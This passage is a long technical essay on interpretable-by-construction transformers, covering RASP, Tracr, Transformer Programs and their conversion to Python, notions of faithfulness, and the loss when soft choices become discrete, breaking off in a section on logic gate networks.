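# Do models trained to be interpretable yield faithful discrete programs?

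## What the claim is and what would count as evidence

A neural network computes its answers from its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the network does well on example data. Reading these numbers reveals almost nothing about how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain this, and much of it studies networks that have already been trained. Trying to recover the actual algorithm from the weights is called mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering. Other researchers restrict the network's architecture or training in advance, so that whatever it learns has to take a form that people can read. Such a model is called interpretable by construction.

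The strong claim for these models is that training can produce a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained small networks under constraints that let them automatically convert the trained weights into Python code. They described the networks as "mechanistically interpretable by design" and the code as "functionally identical" to the network it came from. They argued that reverse engineering takes a great deal of manual effort and still falls short of a complete and faithful description of the algorithm. A model that comes with its own source code would not need reverse engineering. *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts algorithms from an architecture called the Discrete Transformer, is a recent example of work with this aim and uses the phrase "verifiable, human-readable programs". Related methods produce sets of rules or logic circuits instead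 of code.

The claim has three parts: the program matches the model, it solves the task, and a person can understand it. Each can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often gives little or no support to the others.

### Transformers, RASP and Tracr

Many of these models are variants of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in toy tasks, single letters and digits. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates these vectors.

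Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For every position, an attention head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at each position in the sequence, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the average of the positions' "values" under those weights. The feed-forward part, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what was there before. If x is the set of vectors entering a layer, then, leaving aside a normalisation step, the layer computes

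h = x + Attention(x), and then x′ = h + MLP(h).

The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. It is a shared memory that every component reads from and writes to. One reason an ordinary transformer is hard to interpret is that several attention heads may write to the same part of the stream, which mixes their contributions. After the last layer, a classifier converts the vectors into a score for each possible answer.

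*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) recasts the transformer's operations as a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. Arithmetic or logic applied at each position corresponds to the feed-forward part, while the operations select and aggregate together correspond to attention. Select determines which positions each position draws on, and aggregate averages the values at those positions.

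Their program for reversing a word shows both at work on the three tokens of "hey". The positions are [0, 1, 2]. The position that each output should copy from is the length minus the position minus one, which gives [2, 1, 0]. Select compares the two sequences and marks every pair that is equal, with one row for each output position and one column for each input position:

```
          h  e  y
output 0  F  F  T
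output 1  F  T  F
output 2  T  F  F
```

Aggregate then goes through the table and fetches the marked token from each row, which yields "yeh". Each row marks a single position, so there is nothing to average. If select instead marks all earlier positions and aggregate receives the values [1, 2, 3], the result is [0, 1, 1.5]. The first position gets zero because it has no predecessors, and the last gets the mean of 1 and 2.

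RASP either selects a position or doesn't, and it gives every selected position equal weight, while the attention weights in an ordinary trained transformer can take any value between zero and one. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody knows how to write one in any programming language. Training might produce a program for a task that no person could have programmed, but whether a person could follow that program is an open question.

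Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. It then translates each operation separately into an attention or feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers in dependency order, joins them into a model, and writes out the weight matrices. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and two hold the program's variables: whether the current token is "x", and the running fraction.

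In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) present another such compiler, for a symbolic language of their own, and call the resulting networks "100% mechanistically interpretable" by construction. In both projects, a person wrote the readable program first and the network learned nothing from data. Friedman and colleagues wanted to go from learned weights to code instead, but observed that no clear method exists for turning an arbitrary transformer into RASP. They therefore designed the Transformer Program, a transformer constrained so that it can always be translated into code.

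### From the trained model to the reader

Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a network through small adjustments, but a discrete choice such as "read variable A and ignore variable B" can't be adjusted slightly. Researchers therefore train a soft model, in which each discrete choice is a weighted mixture of the options. After training, they create the hard model by replacing each mixture with its most heavily weighted option. The extracted program is the code, rules or formulas written out from the hard model. People may then compare that program with a task specification, which states the right answer for every input, and may try to read it.

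Something can go wrong at each of these steps. Suppose a component of the soft model reads 60 per cent of variable A and 40 per cent of variable B, and later layers have adapted to the blend. The hard model passes them only A, so their results may get worse. The discretisation gap is the difference in performance between the soft and hard models. Converting the hard model to code is mechanical and should lose nothing, but the converter can handle ties, rounding or padding differently from the network. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately because they cannot assume that all three give the same answers.

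A program that reproduces the model exactly may still fail the task. Lee and colleagues name three requirements for establishing that a learned program is correct. The architecture must be able to represent a correct program (expressivity), training must find one and keep it as the model's choices become discrete (trainability), and someone must be able to check it over a stated set of inputs (verifiability). A correct program written by hand proves only that the architecture can represent one.

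A program can match a model exactly and still get the task wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is trained to report the largest of three digits, but by accident the middle digit in its training data is never larger than both of the others. The model learns to return the larger of the first and last digits, and the extracted program is exactly that rule. Given 3, 9, 5, the model and the program both answer 5, but the right answer is 9. There are only 1,000 possible inputs, few enough to count every case. The table also includes two other programs that someone might offer as descriptions of the same model.

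| Program | Agrees with the model | Agrees with the task | Same steps as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of first and last digit | 1,000 of 1,000 | 715 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Stored list of the model's 1,000 answers | 1,000 of 1,000 | 715 of 1,000 | No |
| Largest of all three digits | 715 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | No |

The extracted program is perfectly faithful to the model but gives the wrong answer on more than a quarter of the inputs. A test set drawn the same way as the training data would show 100 per cent accuracy, because the accident that misled the model would also hide the error. Reading the rule exposes the error at once, which is the best argument for having the program. Lee and colleagues found a similar, real case in a program that reports how often each symbol occurs in its input. Given seven copies of one symbol, it counts them correctly but answers six, because seven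 is missing from its list of possible answers.

A program can be correct in this sense, agreeing with its specification, only if a specification exists. Sorting has a specification, but recognising the names of people and companies in news reports has only labelled examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need interpretability precisely when the problem statement is incomplete, for instance when nobody can list every way a system might be unsafe or unfair. But researchers can test extracted programs most exactly on tasks such as sorting, where a complete specification would let them find errors without reading any code.

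### Two kinds of faithfulness

Faithfulness is agreement between a program and the model it describes. Agreement in outputs alone is a limited achievement, because the stored list of 1,000 answers matches the model's answers without error but contains nothing about how the model produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. In its definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it implies stay close to the model's actual activations xᵢ at every layer i.

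Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that faithfulness, defined this way, is a matter of degree and holds only for a stated range of inputs. They propose a stricter test, in which the explanation of each component must contain enough detail to reconstruct what that component computes, within a chosen tolerance. At zero tolerance, reconstructing every component also reconstructs the whole model, so an explanation that passes the test must match the model's outputs, though one that matches the outputs may still fail the test.

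Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to compile a RASP program for sorting distinct numbers, then trained a compressed version of the resulting model with a narrower residual stream. The training penalised both wrong outputs and departures from the original model's layer outputs. The compressed model reached nearly perfect accuracy. Despite the second penalty, however, the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at around 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancy came from one variable, the position to which each number should move. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. The RASP program still predicted the compressed model's answers but no longer described its computation exactly.

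An extracted program should have both kinds of faithfulness because the converter writes each piece of code from one component of the hard model. A program that researchers fit to a model's answers after training has no such link to the model's components. Comparing outputs can show that the fitted program predicts the model well, but not whether it follows the same steps.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because those measure plausibility. Nor should the tests use the correct answers to the task, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. So the fact that an expert finds a program sensible, or that it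 scores high accuracy, doesn't show that it matches the model.

They also expect that a strictly faithful interpretation will probably never be found, because an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information. That argument is weaker against an extracted program, which is meant to be the hard model in another notation. But it applies again when a reader sums up 300 lines of code in a sentence, because that summary is an approximation and may be false for some inputs on which the code matches the model exactly.

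Language models that are interpretable by design but do not reduce to code need a different test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for attributions, which are scores for how relevant parts of the computation were to an output. The scores must predict, within a tolerance, the effect of intervening on those parts, and the interventions must be of a kind covered by the model's training.

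### What understanding a program could mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the parameters of the whole model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for the prediction. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure and could come from, for example, a proof that training will converge to a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep networks. Constrained transformers learn by gradient descent over soft choices, so a readable result does not make their training algorithmically transparent.

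Lipton argued that no class of model is simulatable at every size, because human capacity is limited and what counts as reasonable time can vary only so much. Contrary to common usage, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can grow at different rates. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, yet each prediction takes only 20 questions. A person might trace any single input through such a tree and still have no idea what it does in general. The same can be true of long programs with many branches.

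Decomposability can also exist alone. Friedman and colleagues write that for more complex tasks, their programs are best understood as a collection of individually interpretable functions rather than as one interpretable algorithm. In Lipton's terms, they are claiming decomposability without simulatability, which is much weaker than claiming that a person can read the program and know what the model does.

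How to measure any of this is the subject of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sort evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation a participant sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation the participant has to say what change would lead the model to a different output.
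- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the sparsity of a model or the depth of a tree.

Forward simulation scores simulatability by asking participants to predict the model's answer rather than the true one, so the score is separate from the model's correctness. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the class of models, or the quantity being optimised, tracks human understanding. Calling a model interpretable because it is available as Python, or because it has few rules, relies on a proxy, and the strength of that argument depends on the evidence that people can understand code or rules of that kind and length.

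Human experiments have a limit too, because they can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

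### The case for interpretable models, and the reply

The best-known argument for building interpretable models is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

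An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it provides its own explanation.

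Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretability costs accuracy. In work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions further. A list of three rules based on age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors. She limits this argument mainly to structured data with meaningful features. For computer vision she claims only that some forms of interpretability come without a loss of accuracy. Her evidence therefore does not settle whether constrained transformers lose accuracy on text or other raw sequences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which takes up Rudin's argument for language models, reports that performance often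 drops as models become more interpretable, and that making up the loss would currently require impractically large models.

Critics of the argument mostly accept Rudin's point about explanations but dispute what follows from a model having a readable form. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". They cite attention weights, which some researchers treated as a built-in explanation of a model's decisions until later studies cast doubt on this. The objection is strongest when only one component of a model is readable. If the entire computation is readable, the remaining question is whether the conversion to that form is exact, which can be tested.

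Even an exact conversion to a discrete program may not make a model understandable. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. A large decision tree is fully transparent but may still overwhelm readers, who then need further processing, such as a few rules extracted from the tree, to make sense of it. People can also misread a tree by assuming that the feature at its root is the most important, as they tend to do, which is not necessarily true. And a model that is clear to its engineers may mean nothing to a patient or a judge, so a claim of interpretability is incomplete without a specified audience.

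Rudin partly concedes this. Sokol and Vogt cite her remark that some transparent models lose their interpretability when they grow very large, though the fragment relevant to one decision may stay small. The people who build extracted programs have similar reservations. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that one might question whether programs are still easier to understand as they get longer, and that theirs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". Lee and colleagues examined two programs, each more than 2,000 lines long, that rank symbols by how often they occur. They could explain particular wrong answers but did not recover either program's ranking algorithm.

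## How Transformer Programs are trained and converted to Python

Friedman and colleagues designed the Transformer Program so that every part of the trained network corresponds to a short piece of code. They constrained the residual stream to hold a fixed set of named variables instead of one undivided vector. They also constrained each attention head or feed-forward block to compute its output from a few of those variables, using a rule that a converter can write out in full. In the extracted code, only the last step, which turns the variables into an answer, still uses real-valued weights.

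### Named variables and gates

A categorical variable takes one of k values, such as the ten possible tokens in a toy task. The network stores it as a one-hot vector, a list of k numbers with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere. If the values are a, b, c and d, then c becomes [0, 0, 1, 0]. With m variables, the vector at each position in the sequence is m one-hot vectors joined end to end, or mk numbers in all.

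An attention head in an ordinary transformer computes its query, key and value from the whole vector, using matrices whose entries can be any numbers. A head in a Transformer Program must instead pick one variable for each of these three roles. It does so with a gate π, a list of m numbers in which exactly one entry is 1. The gate determines the matrix through which the head reads from the residual stream:

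W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI]

Here I is the k-by-k identity matrix, and the semicolons separate vertically stacked blocks. Multiplying the residual vector by W keeps the block whose gate entry is 1 and drops the rest. If the variables are token and position, in that order, a head with the gate [0, 1] reads the position. Each head has three gates, π_Q, π_K and π_V, for the query, key and value.

A Transformer Program appends each component's output to the residual stream as a new block instead of adding it to a running total. Each head therefore creates a new variable that later layers can read separately from the others. A model that starts with two variables and has L layers of H categorical heads ends with 2 + LH variables and a residual stream of (2 + LH)k numbers.

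For tasks with fewer than 100 different tokens, one variable is enough to identify the token. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would make k far too large, so Friedman and colleagues train the model to represent each word with several smaller variables. Their best program for recognising names in news reports uses four variables with 32 values each. The values are unlabeled, so a reader has to work out what each one means from the list of words that share it.

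### Attention as a table of matches

Once a head has its query and key variables, it needs a rule for matching them. The rule is a predicate matrix P with k rows and k columns, in which each row contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0. Each row stands for a query value, and the column with the 1 gives the key value that it matches. If x is the table of residual vectors, with one row per position in the sequence, the head computes the score matrix

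S = (xW_Q) P (xW_K)ᵀ.

The product xW_Q is the one-hot query at each position. Multiplying it by P turns each query into the one-hot code of the key value it should match, and the final product compares that code with the key at every position. Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the query at position i matches the key at position j, and 0 otherwise. S is therefore the same kind of true-or-false table that select produces in RASP.

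Several positions can hold the matching key value, and RASP would average over them. But the average of "a" and "b" is not a letter, so averaging would destroy the categorical variable. Friedman and colleagues use hard attention instead, in which each query attends to exactly one position:

Aᵢ = one-hot(argmaxⱼ Sᵢⱼ)

Argmax means the position j with the highest score. If nothing matches, the head defaults to the first position, which holds the beginning-of-sequence marker. If several positions match, it takes the nearest. The network implements both rules by adjusting the scores. It adds 1 − maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ, which is 1 when there is no match and 0 when there is one, to the first position's score. To break ties, it multiplies each score by a factor that falls with distance, from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N for a position N steps away. A position's score for itself also gets the factor 1/N.

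Friedman and colleagues also tried predicate matrices with several 1s per row. Such a matrix can express "less than" directly, which is useful for sorting and hard to express with a single 1 per row. In preliminary experiments, models with these matrices performed about as well, but the researchers found them harder to understand and kept the stricter rule.

### A worked example

The simplest Transformer Program in the paper solves a small task in which the input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter. The model must output the digit that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks. Every variable has ten possible values. For tokens, these are four letters, four digits, a start marker and a padding symbol. Each position can attend only to earlier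 ones.

The layer 1 head uses position as both query and key, and token as its value. Its predicate matrix pairs position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on, so the head copies the previous token. The layer 2 head uses the current token as its query, the output of layer 1 as its key, and token again as its value. Its predicate matrix pairs each letter with itself.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
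|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of layer 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Output of layer 2 | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

The query at position 7 is "a". Layer 1 writes "a" at position 2 because the previous token is "a", so the layer 2 head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which is 1. Researchers who study ordinary transformers call this two-step mechanism an induction head.

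The algorithm relies on the default rule when a letter has no earlier match, as with the "b" at position 3. Layer 2 then writes the start marker, which the classifier can translate as "unknown". The tie rule makes no difference here, because a letter always has the same digit after it within one sequence. If another "b" came later, it would match both position 4 and position 6, but either match would give the same digit.

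### Counting and lookup tables

A categorical head copies one value and so cannot count. Friedman and colleagues therefore add numerical heads, which match queries and keys in the same way but sum the values at all matching positions:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ

The only numerical variable at the input, v, equals 1 at every position, so a numerical head's sum is the number of matches. A head that matches each token with every occurrence of the same token converts "abbc" into 1, 2, 2, 1. If there is no match, the head outputs 0, with no default match. Standard attention computes an average rather than a sum, but a standard transformer can produce the same counts by combining an attention head with a feed-forward block.

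Numerical heads in later layers can add up counts from earlier layers. In one of the counting programs that Lee and colleagues retrained, an input with seven copies of a symbol gives a count of seven at each of those positions, and another head adds these counts to get 49. The outputs are whole numbers with a known upper limit. If the longest input has N positions, a count in the first layer can't exceed N, and a sum of such counts can't exceed N².

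These limits make it practical to convert the feed-forward blocks into lookup tables. Each block reads two variables and writes one new categorical variable. Internally it is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and its weights are no more readable than those of any other network. But two variables with k values each have only k² combinations, so the converter can run the network on every combination and record the results in a table. The table has 64 entries when k is 8 and 256 when k is 16. With four input variables and k at 32, it would need more than a million. For numerical inputs, the upper limit on the counts keeps the table finite. For example, two counts between 0 and 8 have 81 combinations.

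The values in such a table may have no meaning by themselves. One learned program computes, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. One of the program's feed-forward blocks outputs 4 if a count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is higher. These outputs are arbitrary labels, so a reader can only find out what they do by tracing where later components use them.

### Training a distribution over programs

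Even the two-head example allows about 2 × 10²² programs, not counting the classifier. The layer 1 head has two possible variables for each of three roles and ten possible key values for each of ten rows, which gives 2³ × 10¹⁰ combinations. The layer 2 head has three possible variables for each role, which gives 3³ × 10¹⁰.

Friedman and colleagues search this space by training a probability distribution over programs. Each gate has one adjustable score for every variable it could choose, and each row of a predicate matrix has one for every key value. The softmax function turns a set of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let Φ stand for all the scores and θ for one complete set of discrete choices. The probability p(θ | Φ) is then the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Training minimises the average loss over programs drawn from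 this distribution:

L = E_θ∼p(θ|Φ) [ E_(w,y)∼D [ −log p(y | w; θ) ] ]
≈ (1/S) Σₛ E_(w,y)∼D [ −log p(y | w; θₛ) ]

In this formula, w is an input from the training data D, y is the right answer, and p(y | w; θ) is the probability that the program θ assigns to y. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The second line replaces the average over all programs with an average over S sampled ones. The experiments use S = 1 at each training step.

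Because gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice, the Gumbel-Softmax method samples a mixture of the options instead. If the options have scores zᵢ, it adds random noise gᵢ to each, divides by a temperature τ, and applies softmax:

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each option gets the largest weight with probability equal to its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the weights yᵢ change smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the scores.

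The temperature controls how close each sample is to a discrete choice. If two options have scores of 1.0 and 0.4 after noise is added, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 3, and 0.65 and 0.35 at a temperature of 1. At 0.01, the higher-scoring option gets almost all the weight.

High temperatures give useful gradients for every option, but they train the later layers on blends that no extracted program can contain. Low temperatures produce samples that resemble real programs, but the gradients are mostly close to zero and occasionally huge. Friedman and colleagues therefore anneal the temperature, lowering it by a constant factor at every step from 3.0 to 0.01, usually over 250 passes through the training data. It drops below 1 after about a fifth of the training and is about 0.17 halfway through. They also apply the Gumbel-Softmax to hard attention, so during training a query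 can draw on several positions at once.

Lowering the temperature makes each sample sharper, but it does not make successive samples agree. If two options have equal scores, a near-zero temperature yields one of them half the time and the other half the time. The samples settle on a single program only if training pushes one score well above the others. After training, Friedman and colleagues drop the noise and keep the highest-scoring option for every gate and every row:

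θ* = argmax_θ p(θ | Φ)

They also switch the attention from weighted to hard. The result is the hard model. The final classifier and the small networks inside the feed-forward blocks have ordinary weights, which gradient descent trains directly.

### Writing the hard model as Python

The converter turns each attention head into a predicate function that takes a query value and a key value and returns true or false. A library function then applies the function to the sequence, together with the default and tie rules. For the two heads of the worked example, the code looks roughly like this, with simpler names and without the restriction to earlier positions:

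```python
def match_1(query_position, key_position):
    if query_position in {1, 9}: return key_position == 0
    if query_position == 2:      return key_position == 1
    if query_position == 3:      return key_position == 2
    ...
```

def match_2(current, copied):
    if current == "a": return copied == "a"
    if current == "b": return copied == "b"
    ...

previous = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, match_1), tokens)
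found    = aggregate(select_closest(previous, tokens, match_2), tokens)
```

Each branch is one or more rows of a predicate matrix, and the gates have become the arguments in the last two lines. "Copies the previous token" is not quite an accurate summary of the code, because the branch for positions 1 and 9 matches position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. This has no effect on layer 2, since position 9 is the last one and no later position can read what layer 1 writes there.

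The converter also makes the code easier to read. It merges query values that match the same key into one branch, makes the most common output of a lookup table the default, and deletes branches that can never run. It identifies which variables hold tokens, so the code can refer to "a" instead of an integer.

The classifier stays numerical. It has a weight for every combination of a categorical value and a possible answer, and another for every combination of a numerical variable and an answer. The score of an answer c is

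score(c) = Σ_v w(v, value of v, c) + Σ_n w(n, c) × n,

where v runs over the categorical variables and n over the numerical ones. The program returns the answer with the highest score. In a conference presentation of the work, Friedman and colleagues labelled the two parts of the model accurately, as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The extracted Python looks up the classifier's weights in a separate file and adds up the contributions.

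In one of Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking symbols by frequency, the answer depends on the weighted sum of the input variables and the outputs of 96 attention and feed-forward components. One numerical head correctly counts two copies of the symbol 3. The classifier multiplies this count by a weight of about −4.06 for the answer 3 and about 1.07 for the answer 1, which lowers the score for 3 by 8.13 and raises the score for 1 by 2.14. At that output position, the two highest-scoring answers end up less than 0.005 apart, so saving the weights to only two decimal places could have changed the result. A reader can follow exactly how the program computes each count and still be unable to predict the answer without doing the arithmetic.

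### Why the code matches the hard model

Friedman and colleagues argue from the program's construction that it is functionally identical to the hard model. Both start with the same tokens and positions. If they agree on every variable before a layer, they must also agree on the variables that layer adds, because each of its components depends on only a few variables with finitely many values, and the converter has recorded the component's output for every combination. They therefore still agree at the last layer, where both apply the same classifier weights.

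The converter lists the possible inputs of each component, so it never has to list those of the whole model. There are more than a billion strings of 15 brackets of two types, but a categorical feed-forward block in a model for such strings has only 256 possible inputs. Any network with a finite set of inputs is equivalent to some lookup table, but the constraints on a Transformer Program keep its tables small enough to print and connect them through variables that a reader can trace.

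The argument is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the network and the Python library implement the same rules, including the rule for breaking ties. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, the factor depends only on distance, so a match two steps to the left and a match two steps to the right are still tied, and both implementations must select the same match. The converter must also delete only unreachable branches. Running the model and the code on the same inputs would test these assumptions.

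The guarantee applies only after every mixture has become a single choice, so it does not cover the soft model that gradient descent was improving. It also does not make the program correct, because the converter would reproduce an untrained network's useless answers just as exactly. An equivalent program can be long, too. Friedman and colleagues' converter produced 9,975 lines for one bracket task, which pruning reduced to 892 without changing what the program computes. A table that maps pairs of arbitrary labels to other arbitrary labels can be exact without helping anyone understand the algorithm.

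On the algorithmic tasks, the guarantee also covers only inputs up to the length of the longest training input. The position variable has only one value for each position in that input, so the program has no rules for longer inputs, even if a reader can see how the pattern should continue.

### What Adaptive Transformer Programs change

Friedman and colleagues considered two extensions that would make their models more expressive, but warned that both would make the programs harder to read. One is score-based attention, in which a head ranks the possible keys instead of matching one. With ten key values, each query would have 3,628,800 possible rankings instead of ten possible matches. The other is to let numerical variables take learned values, which might make it impossible to list every input of a feed-forward block.

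In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) added versions of both and changed the training method. They report higher accuracy and shorter code on most of the algorithmic tasks, but Lee and colleagues' implementation of these changes scored below its baseline on frequency ranking.

The change to training replaces the Gumbel-Softmax gradually with a function called Sparsemax. Both turn noisy scores into weights that sum to one, but Sparsemax picks the set of weights closest to the scores in ordinary geometric distance. As *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) notes, this produces exact zeros, whereas softmax always leaves every option with some weight. For the scores 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, softmax gives 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09, while Sparsemax gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. During training, Lai-Dang and colleagues blend the two:

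y = (1 − α) y_soft + α y_sparse, with α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

As the temperature τ falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1 and training shifts to Sparsemax. The paper's appendix reverses the values of α outside this range, giving 1 for high temperatures and 0 for low ones. This is probably an error, since the text consistently describes a move towards Sparsemax.

Sparsemax doesn't guarantee a discrete choice either, because it still mixes the top two options when their scores are less than 1 apart. Dividing the scores by a small temperature makes this mixing rare, and taking the highest-scoring option at the end eliminates it. This part of the method affects only which program training finds, so the argument for exact extraction still holds.

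The new attention mechanism raises a harder problem. Each head now computes a categorical pattern A_cat, as before, and a score-based pattern A_score, and it combines them with a mixing weight g between 0 and 1:

A = g A_cat + (1 − g) A_score

A small neural network computes g from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between A_cat and a reference pattern, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a large divergence as a sign of uncertainty, in which case the head is supposed to rely more on the scores. But the reference pattern changes during training. It starts out uniform, and a confident choice of one position differs more from a uniform pattern than an undecided one does, so at first a large divergence indicates confidence. By the end of training, the reference pattern is almost identical to the categorical head's own top choice.

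If the categorical pattern in the hard model is one-hot, the divergence is tiny and the same for every query in sequences of a given length. The small network then always receives the same input, so g is constant. Whether a discrete program remains depends on that constant and on how the final model uses the mixture. Suppose g is 0.6, the categorical pattern points to position 2 and the score-based pattern points to position 5. If the head uses the mixture directly, it outputs 60 per cent of the value at position 2 plus 40 per cent of the value at position 5, which is not a categorical value. If it takes only the position with the most weight, it selects the categorical position whenever g is above 0.5, and the predicate function describes the head exactly. When g is below 0.5, the scores can change which position the head selects, so a faithful program would have to include them.

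It is unclear from the paper which of these applies. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction as essentially unchanged from the original method and say that uncertainty-aware training is reflected in the resulting predicates. The code they print contains predicate functions and calls to select the closest match, but no score function or mixing weight. They do not report comparing the trained model's outputs with those of the extracted code. One could write a discrete program for the mixed head, since queries and keys still have finitely many values, but it would need the rankings that Friedman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Without those rankings, or evidence that they never affect the result, the extracted code may only approximate the model.

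The new numerical attention adds position information to the values before summing them. This information combines learned numbers with fixed wave-like functions of position, so the sums need not be whole numbers. This makes the feed-forward blocks harder to write out as lookup tables. With eight positions, an ordinary count has nine possible values. If each position contributes its own fixed number, every subset of positions can produce a different sum, giving up to 256 possible values. A lookup table for two such variables then grows from 81 entries to up to 65,536. The table is still finite, but a reader would no longer recognise its inputs as counts.

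## What is lost when soft choices become discrete

Exact extraction starts from the hard model, so it can't prevent losses that occur earlier, when soft choices are made discrete. At that step, components that have adapted to mixtures start receiving single choices, and their outputs change. These changes alter the next layer's inputs, so the error can grow with depth.

A mixture can also carry more information than a single choice. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and a component passes on 0.6A + 0.4B. Each combination of A and B gives a different result (0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1), so a later component can recover both values from one number. Rounding the weights to 1 and 0 leaves only A, and later components can't recover B from it. The soft model may therefore have relied on a method that no hard model of the same size can use.

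### Learning a circuit from 16 gates

Much of the research on this problem uses differentiable logic gate networks, which *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced. A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. It has four possible inputs and can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gates, including AND, OR, "copy the first input" and "always 0". Each neuron in the network reads the outputs of two neurons in the previous layer, and training selects one of the 16 gates for it. In the original design, the connections are random and fixed.

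Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, explain how gradient descent can make this choice. Each gate becomes a formula that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. AND becomes a × b, and exclusive or becomes a + b − 2ab. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent inputs equal 1, each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1. The neuron then outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates:

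f(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(a, b)

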